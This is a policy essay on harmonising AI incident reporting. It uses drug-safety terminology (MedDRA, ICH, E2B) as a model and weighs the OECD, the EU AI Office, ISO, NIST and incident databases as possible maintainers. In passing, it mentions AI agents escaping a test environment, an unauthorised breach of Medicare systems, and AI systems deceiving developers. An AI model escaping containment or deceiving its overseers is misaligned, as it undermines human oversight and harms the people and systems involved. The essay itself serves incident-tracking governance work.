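Several organisations have proposed what AI incident reports should contain. The OECD's 29 criteria cover the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, and the system's data, model and task. CSET researchers have proposed that mandatory reports include the type of event, the harm and its severity, technical data about the system, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The Commission's templates add product identifiers, according to a review by Sidhu and colleagues.

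These proposals overlap considerably, so agreement on the fields looks achievable. The questions Arnold and Llerena still had about Hugging Face help test whether the fields are the right ones. They wanted to know how strong the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how the agents' safeguards differed from those of the public version. They also asked when OpenAI detected the breach, how long it took to contain, and whether similar events had happened before. A form designed around a product and its customers could easily omit the first three. The state laws require little more than a date and a summary, so they would leave out most of these details.

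Even a perfect form does not determine which events companies must report. If Australia and California adopted the same form, and Australia required a report of any unauthorised access to an outside system, the Medicare breach would appear in Australia's records but probably not in California's. The identical fields would not reveal that a report was missing.

By contrast, the US states word their threshold identically, but it is so high that they may have few reports to compare. Arnold and Llerena would lower it by requiring reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or that show a failure of safety measures. These criteria would cover all three events, if the researchers are right about RubyGems. FDA's rule for drugs also uses "unexpected", but there the word has a fixed meaning because anyone can check whether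 the label mentions a reaction. AI models have no equivalent label, although a developer's published safety report could serve as one if it listed known failures clearly.

Companies that agree on the form and the threshold could still describe the same event in different words. One might file an escape from a test environment under "security breach" and another under "misalignment", as OpenAI did with two events in the same year. Neither the OECD's criteria nor the state laws supply a detailed shared list of events to code, and no one has settled who would maintain one.

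Drug regulators reached these agreements one at a time. ICH settled the criteria for seriousness in 1994, the first version of E2B in 1997 and the first release of MedDRA in 1999. The regulators never made their reporting duties identical, and their rules on unexpected reactions differ, but they share a set of criteria that every report records separately.

AI reports could work the same way. Each would record whether anyone was injured, whether data or property was damaged, whether the system entered an outside network without permission, whether it deceived its developer, and whether the event happened during a test. The Medicare report would be marked "yes" for unauthorised access and testing, and "no" or "unknown" for the rest. Lawmakers could then keep different reporting thresholds, and analysts could still select the same kind of event from each country's records. They could find only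 events that at least one participating country's law makes reportable.

The law would also have to let the countries exchange the reports. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena warn that some US state laws restrict what states may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, which is where the first signs of an escape are most likely to appear.

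## Who owns and changes the terminology

If several countries want to code AI incidents with the same list of events, someone has to own the list, pay for its upkeep and decide which new terms to accept. Drug regulators and companies faced these questions when they created MedDRA in the 1990s and have since changed some of their answers.

### How MedDRA replaced the WHO's list

WHO's drug monitoring programme already had a vocabulary for side effects, the WHO Adverse Reaction Terminology (WHO-ART), and the programme's centre in Uppsala held the copyright. According to MedDRA MSSO, WHO-ART and the other vocabularies in use at the time had too few specific terms, offered few ways to group reports for analysis, and handled syndromes poorly. Companies also tended to code side effects from a medicine's clinical trials in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and later reports in WHO-ART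 or a national list, which made it hard to follow one side effect through a product's life. Organisations that could afford it wrote their own vocabularies.

ICH gave the problem to a working group of regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States, on which WHO had only an observer. The group started from a terminology that Britain's medicines regulator had developed rather than WHO-ART. ICH approved version 2.0 for use in July 1997 and chose the maintenance organisation through an open tender.

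WHO's programme was open to countries around the world, but regulators in the largest drug markets backed MedDRA. O'Hare and colleagues write that MedDRA started to become an international standard when the regulators of the EU, Japan and the United States adopted it. Companies that sold medicines in those markets then had a strong reason to code everything in MedDRA, and a smaller country that kept WHO-ART would have had to convert the companies' data. The change still took a long time. Mezher (2017), in *ICH Updates on MedDRA, New Members and Guidelines*, reports that the Uppsala centre was helping countries move from its own list, WHO-ART, to MedDRA, which had by then been available for 18 years.

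The United States left the WHO in January 2026, a year after giving notice. This had no direct effect on MedDRA or the E2B format, because both belong to ICH, where FDA is a member in its own right. The withdrawal matters more for VigiBase, which the Uppsala centre runs for WHO's programme. Panajotovikj and Mestres found more than half of FDA's reports in VigiBase, but they counted at the end of 2025, before the withdrawal. A newer count of the same overlap would show whether FDA kept sending reports afterward. Even if the transfers stopped, the Uppsala centre could download the reports that FDA publishes, which are already coded in MedDRA.

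### The owner, the committee and the contractor

For years an industry federation, rather than ICH, formally owned MedDRA, the regulators' vocabulary. According to the National Library of Medicine, the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA), which represents drug companies, owned it as trustee for ICH. IFPMA also signed the contract with the maintenance organisation, according to slides from MedDRA MSSO (2008). ICH, however, appointed the board that oversaw the work.

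ICH probably needed a trustee because it began as a series of conferences. According to IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*, it became a non-profit organisation under Swiss law only in October 2015. ICH now owns MedDRA. The committee now called the MedDRA Steering Committee directs the work, and MedDRA MSSO carries it out. A group of AI regulators without its own legal entity would face the same problem ICH did, since it could not easily hold a copyright or hire a contractor.

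The founding regions long controlled MedDRA. Until 2014, only the EU, Japan and the United States had members on the ICH committee that appointed MedDRA's board, according to *Health Canada, Swissmedic Join ICH* (2014) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Any one member could block a proposed ICH guideline. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) lists the MedDRA committee's members as the ICH parties and the British and Canadian regulators, with WHO still an observer.

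GMP Publishing (2025) reports that the regulators of China and Saudi Arabia then joined the committee and IFPMA became an observer. By then, more than 9,000 organisations in 141 countries were using MedDRA, so most of those countries had no representative of their own on the committee. IFPMA now represents companies outside the founding regions. One of its delegates to the committee is head of drug safety at HUTCHMED, a Chinese company.

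The founders can defend this arrangement because they did the early work and a small committee can agree more easily than one with 141 members. But by the time China joined, MedDRA was 26 years old and had tens of thousands of terms. A late member can influence later changes, but it cannot easily reopen decisions about the hierarchy's structure, because every change to an old term disturbs existing records.

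### How a new term gets in

Suppose a coder at a regulator in Kenya keeps receiving reports of a reaction for which MedDRA has no good term. The coder can submit a change request online. MedDRA MSSO's medical officers, helped by an international panel, check whether the term is medically accurate and follows MedDRA's conventions. If they approve it, the term goes into the next release. Users can also request changes to existing terms, standardised queries and translations.

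The coder's agency can propose a new term without a seat on the committee. But O'Hare and colleagues describe the request system as a service for MedDRA users, so a patient who cannot find a term for a symptom would have to persuade a subscriber to propose one.

MedDRA's maintainers approved 76% of the requests they processed for version 29.0, according to RegIntelHub. The share was 80% for version 25.1. IMDRF accepted about a third of the requests for its 2026 update of the device codes, less than half of either MedDRA rate. The gap does not prove that MedDRA's reviewers are more lenient, because many MedDRA requests may be for minor wordings that nobody disputes.

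ICH explains that each English release comes with a report on every change the maintainers considered, including those they rejected, and that users can look up requests as far back as version 5.1. A company or regulator can therefore find out whether someone has already proposed a term and why the maintainers rejected it. Readers cannot tell from the overall approval rate whether requests from Kenya are approved as often as those from Germany. The maintainers of an AI terminology could publish the rate for each country so that newer members could check whether their requests were being treated fairly.

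Using English as the master language has a similar drawback. A single master edition keeps 26 translations from diverging, but a concept that exists only in another language needs an English name before it can enter any edition. Expert groups also update the guidance on choosing terms with every release, but O'Hare and colleagues report full translations in only six languages and shortened versions in the rest. The Norwegian coders who struggled with *lavt stoffskifte* needed this kind of guidance.

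Two releases a year are too slow in an emergency, so the committee can approve an extra one, as it did for COVID-19. The maintainers and an ICH expert group announced the new terms on 10 April 2020 and released them nine days later. They also held two webinars for more than 1,100 people so that coders would know about the terms. In normal times, the maintainers publish approved changes every week so that users can prepare for the next release, but everyone starts using them on the same schedule.

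AI incidents would probably need the emergency procedure more often. A new kind of agent can reach millions of users within weeks, and six months is long enough for annotators to file its failures under several unsuitable categories. A volunteer database could add a category in an afternoon, but nobody else would have to adopt it. A committee with authority over many regulators takes longer to decide, but its decision applies to all of them.

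### Who pays, and who may use it

Regulators, academics and healthcare providers can use MedDRA for free. Companies pay a yearly subscription that rises with their turnover. Mezher reports that ICH cut the fees in 2017 and announced a further cut for 2018, because more than 5,000 subscribing organisations were by then sharing the costs. The number of organisations has nearly doubled since.

Under this arrangement, companies pay for the vocabulary that describes harm from their own products. Their associations also have seats on the committee that oversees the maintainers. A company might prefer vague terms for a side effect of its best-selling medicine, such as "emotional lability", which the published report of Study 329 used for suicidal behaviour. But company coders process huge numbers of reports and are often the first to notice a missing term. Free access for regulators in poor countries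 also depends on someone else paying.

Several features of the process limit what one company can do. Medical officers review the requests, regulators sit on the same committee as industry, and other subscribers can see the reasons for a refusal. The number of subscribers may be the best protection, since no single company contributes much of the budget.

An AI terminology would lack that last protection. If fees rose with turnover, a handful of developers could pay for most of it, and the maintainers would be under pressure if one of those developers threatened to leave. Governments could make the fee compulsory for every company legally required to report incidents. A developer could still argue against a term, but could not withhold its fee until the maintainers gave in.

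The licence creates a separate conflict. MedDRA MSSO's *Informace o sdílení dat MedDRA*, a Czech explanation of the rules, states that subscribers may not publish MedDRA or pass it on to third parties, though current subscribers may share it with each other. An organisation that lets its subscription lapse must delete MedDRA from its systems. BioPortal, an online library of biomedical vocabularies, offers MedDRA free for academic and other non-commercial use, but commercial users need a licence.

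The restrictions help fund the work and keep everyone using the same copy. Before MedDRA, many organisations modified the standard vocabularies to suit themselves, which is partly why their data did not match. But an open licence can require people to label modified copies. ICH already does this with MedDRA's introductory guide, which anyone may reproduce, translate or adapt as long as they credit ICH and mark their changes.

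Open access to the terminology matters more for AI incidents than for drug reports. Trained staff code most drug reports, and the public sees only the resulting terms. The AI Incident Database depends on journalists, volunteers and members of the public, who need to read the definitions before they can apply or dispute them. If the categories required a subscription, many of these people could not use them.

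### Maps to other vocabularies

Hospitals record illnesses in vocabularies other than MedDRA. Many use SNOMED CT, a much broader vocabulary for health records, and they use the ICD for statistics and billing. A doctor who reports a side effect has usually already entered it in the patient's record. Regulators could ask hospitals to adopt MedDRA as well, or they could convert the codes.

SNOMED International, which owns SNOMED CT, and MedDRA MSSO built two maps for converting terms, one from SNOMED CT to MedDRA and one in the opposite direction, with help from regulators and industry. The EU's Innovative Medicines Initiative funded the project, according to SNOMED International's *2026 SNOMED CT MedDRA Simple Map package PRODUCTION release available* (2026). Two maps are necessary because the vocabularies differ in detail. Several specific terms in one may map to the same general term in the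 other, and nobody can reverse that step without knowing which specific term the doctor chose.

Maps between terminologies also need upkeep. SNOMED International's *Traceability matrix* (2026) compares the January 2025 and January 2026 releases. The map from MedDRA to SNOMED CT had 99 new or updated entries, and the map from SNOMED CT to MedDRA had 312. The maintainers retired 19 entries from each map. MedDRA's original links to the ICD never had such upkeep, and the maintainers eventually dropped them.

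The choice between one vocabulary and several linked ones depends partly on who does the conversion. If everyone codes in MedDRA, each reporter does a little extra work on every report. If hospitals keep their own vocabulary, two organisations have to maintain the maps for as long as both vocabularies change, and some detail is lost in conversion. The maps are worth maintaining when there are two large, well-funded vocabularies. Five AI taxonomies would need 20 maps to link each one directly to the other four in both directions, or 10 to link each one to and from a common list.

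### Grouping terms that are too detailed

MedDRA's detail helps coders but can make a drug label misleading. The label is supposed to tell doctors and patients which reactions to expect, but if it lists preferred terms one by one, the same medical problem may appear under several names in different places, and each may look rare.

In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 patients, coders record 15 cases of fatigue, 12 of asthenia and 9 of lethargy. A label that includes only reactions affecting at least 2% of patients would list none of them. Six patients are coded with two of the terms, so 30 patients are affected in total. If the company treats the three terms as one concept, the rate is 3% and the label would list it.

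Companies and regulators had devised differing groupings of this kind. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-governmental body that develops guidance on drug safety, took up the problem. CIOMS's *Working groups* records that experts discussed "MedDRA Labelling Groupings" in September 2018 and sent a concept paper to the MedDRA committee. CIOMS published agreed principles in 2024. CIOMS's *Newsletter # 54* (2026) announces a Japanese translation and mentions one in Chinese.

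These groupings have a different purpose from standardised queries, which can include symptoms and test results that only hint at a condition. A label grouping should contain only terms for the same medical concept, because a doctor will read the total as the frequency of that reaction. The total from a liver damage query that included every abnormal blood test would greatly exaggerate the risk if it were printed on a label.

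FDA has also built its own groupings of MedDRA terms for analysing clinical trials. It had 104 of them and planned up to 30 more when it published its FAQ on them. Anyone may request a change, even without a MedDRA subscription. FDA says it will try to harmonise the groupings with other regulators as it gains experience. Until it does, two agencies could report different rates for the same reaction in the same trial from the same underlying terms. But an analyst can fix this in minutes by applying one agency's groupings to both datasets, without rereading the original reports.

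### Who could maintain an AI terminology

The OECD is the obvious candidate to play ICH's role. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article on its AI policy website, describes how it developed its reporting framework. Staff collected 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They cut these to 29 based on relevance, frequency, and feedback from policymakers and experts. Only seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type and severity of harm, and the AI system's connection to it.

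The OECD has already persuaded governments to discuss a common form, though a form is much easier to agree on than thousands of event terms. Its members include the United States, Japan and most EU countries, but not China or India. It also plans to accept incident reports from outside contributors, whose proposals for new terms would be useful.

Unlike the OECD, the EU's AI Office can require companies to report incidents. If it included a set of codes in its reporting form, large developers everywhere would have to learn them, much as drug companies had to learn MedDRA. Other countries might then adopt the codes for convenience, without having any say in them. The AI Office also investigates the companies that report to it, so a developer might hesitate to propose a term for a failure that no regulator had noticed yet.

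*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, helps explain why this could matter. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. Regulators usually ran the mandatory systems, which hold companies to account. Agencies without the power to punish were better placed to run voluntary systems, which are meant to help an industry learn. The US aviation regulator handed its best-known voluntary system to NASA, which has received more than two million reports since 1975.

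By that reasoning, a national institute such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) might be a good home for an AI terminology, and bills in Congress have proposed voluntary AI incident reporting there. But neutrality alone did not secure wide participation in a similar system that NASA also runs for railways, which only 23 of 800 US railroad companies joined. Wei and Heim attribute part of the success in aviation to the regulator's decision to involve the industry early. An American institute would also have trouble persuading other countries that it would treat their proposals equally.

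Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have members from most countries and long experience of writing technical definitions. But their standards usually stay fixed for years, and a list of AI failures would need continual additions. ISO also normally sells its standards, which would raise the same objections as MedDRA's licence.

The independent databases have the most experience classifying AI incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that the databases relied on volunteers and private donations. UL Research Institutes sponsors the AI Incident Database, and a separate organisation edits its content. Wei and Heim note that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, and that neither industry nor government has given such databases much support. They contrast this with a US directory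 of dam failures, which combines records from federal programmes, engineers and private collections. An independent organisation can evidently win official cooperation, but the AI databases have not yet done so.

### Two proposals for organising the system

Wei and Heim list seven choices that the designers of any reporting system must make: its purpose, who reports to whom, which types of incident it covers, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. They do not recommend one institution, and they warn that learning and accountability often require opposite choices, so a country may need two systems. None of the seven choices concerns who maintains the vocabulary, and they leave the details of taxonomies to further research.

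In a firmer proposal for CSET, Dixon and Frase want one government authority to set minimum requirements that other agencies and private organisations could adapt. They call this a federated framework. It would combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and others, and reports from the public. It would also include a standard, authoritative classification and an independent agency to investigate major incidents.

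The proposals are more compatible than they first appear. A country that followed Wei and Heim might have a regulator collect mandatory reports and an institute collect voluntary ones, but it could not combine them without a shared classification. Dixon and Frase describe this problem in American healthcare, where fragmented voluntary reporting led to missing incidents and data that nobody could compare.

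A federated framework needs a central authority, and no government can fill that role for the whole world. Drug regulators managed without a central authority by agreeing on MedDRA through ICH, and each then required it under its own law. Wei and Heim note that a United Nations advisory group has called for a global AI incident system, which would give every country a say. WHO-ART's history suggests that wide membership would not be enough if the regulators of the largest AI markets adopted something else.

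### One taxonomy or several

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. For example, Anthropic described a false tip to the Philadelphia police as having minimal impact, but the police disagreed. If only one taxonomy existed, whoever controlled it would decide whether such an event counted as harm. Hosting several helps prevent this and lets readers see the disagreement.

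Different schemes also suit different users. An engineer wants to know which fault caused a wrongful arrest, and a civil rights lawyer wants to know whose rights it violated. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether any taxonomy can cover every incident in non-overlapping categories and still be detailed enough to be informative. MedDRA's designers avoided the problem by letting a preferred term belong to several organ classes.

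One argument for a common scheme is that databases that define their own terms are hard to compare. Dixon and Frase compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection. In mid-2023 AIAAIC had more than 1,100 entries, and the AI Incident Database had 547 incidents that September. AIAAIC also covers controversies and other kinds of automation, so the totals are not directly comparable. The two also define harm differently. AIAAIC distinguishes harm to outsiders from harm to the organisation that built or used the system, such as damage to its reputation.

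Suppose a shop's pricing software overcharges customers, and a court later fines the shop. AIAAIC's scheme could classify the harm to the customers as external and the harm to the shop as internal. An annotator using CSET's scheme would probably record a financial loss for both the customers and the shop. Both descriptions are correct, but a researcher counting customers harmed by pricing software would have to reread the entries in both collections.

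Using several taxonomies also multiplies the labelling work. If labelling the whole AI Incident Database under one taxonomy takes about 300 hours, three would take about 900. This may partly explain why human annotators have not finished labelling the database under any of them.

MedDRA shows that people can share a vocabulary and still disagree about how to group its terms. FDA's groupings, the CIOMS groupings and the standardised queries all use the same preferred terms. The equivalent for AI would be a common list of observable events, such as "unauthorised form submission" or "wrong dose recommended", and several taxonomies that group those events differently. A researcher could then switch from one taxonomy to another without rereading every incident report.

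The common list of events would give annotators with different interests a starting point they could agree on, but it would not replace all the existing schemes. Nobody can work out from "wrong dose recommended" whether the training data was at fault or whether a patient was hurt. The technical scheme GMF and CSET's harm scheme would therefore still need their own fields, just as IMDRF's device codes have separate fields for causes and consequences.

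### Who could refuse a term

Nobody has settled who would maintain such a list. In the table, the MedDRA row describes current practice, and the other rows are the author's estimates based on how each body normally works.

| Maintainer | Who pays | Who may propose a term | Who can refuse it | Position of other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedDRA's (for comparison) | Companies, by turnover | Any user | Medical officers, overseen by ICH's committee | Free use and a right to propose; few have seats |
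| OECD | Member governments | Members and invited experts | Member governments | Free to adopt the list, without a vote |
| EU AI Office | EU budget | Anyone, through consultations | The Commission | No vote |
| ISO | National standards bodies and buyers | National standards bodies | Members, by vote | Most can join and vote |
| NIST | US taxpayers | Anyone, through consultations | The US government | No vote |
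| AI Incident Database | Donors and volunteers | Any contributor | Its editors | No formal role for any state |

The founders of a terminology give up little by offering other countries free access and the right to propose terms, and both give those countries a reason to join. Sharing the power to reject terms is harder. If every member has a veto, one government can block a term that embarrasses its largest AI company. Under majority rule, the losing side may create its own local codes, and records from different countries would then no longer match.

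This would be a bigger problem for AI than it has been for medicine. Countries rarely disagree about whether itching is a symptom, but they do disagree about what an AI system should be allowed to say. China requires providers to report illegal content, which can include political speech that is lawful elsewhere. If China proposed a term for such speech, other members might refuse to list it as a harm, but Chinese regulators would still need a code for the reports their law requires.

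Drug regulators partly solve this problem with E2B, which has a shared core and extra fields for local requirements. An AI terminology could include a neutral event term, such as "output blocked or removed after release", and let each country record which law the output had broken. Researchers could then compare how often companies withdrew an output without agreeing on whether they should have. This works only if the event can be described without the disputed judgement. A term such as "discriminatory decision" expresses that judgement, so the members would have to agree on a definition or leave the term to the separate taxonomies.
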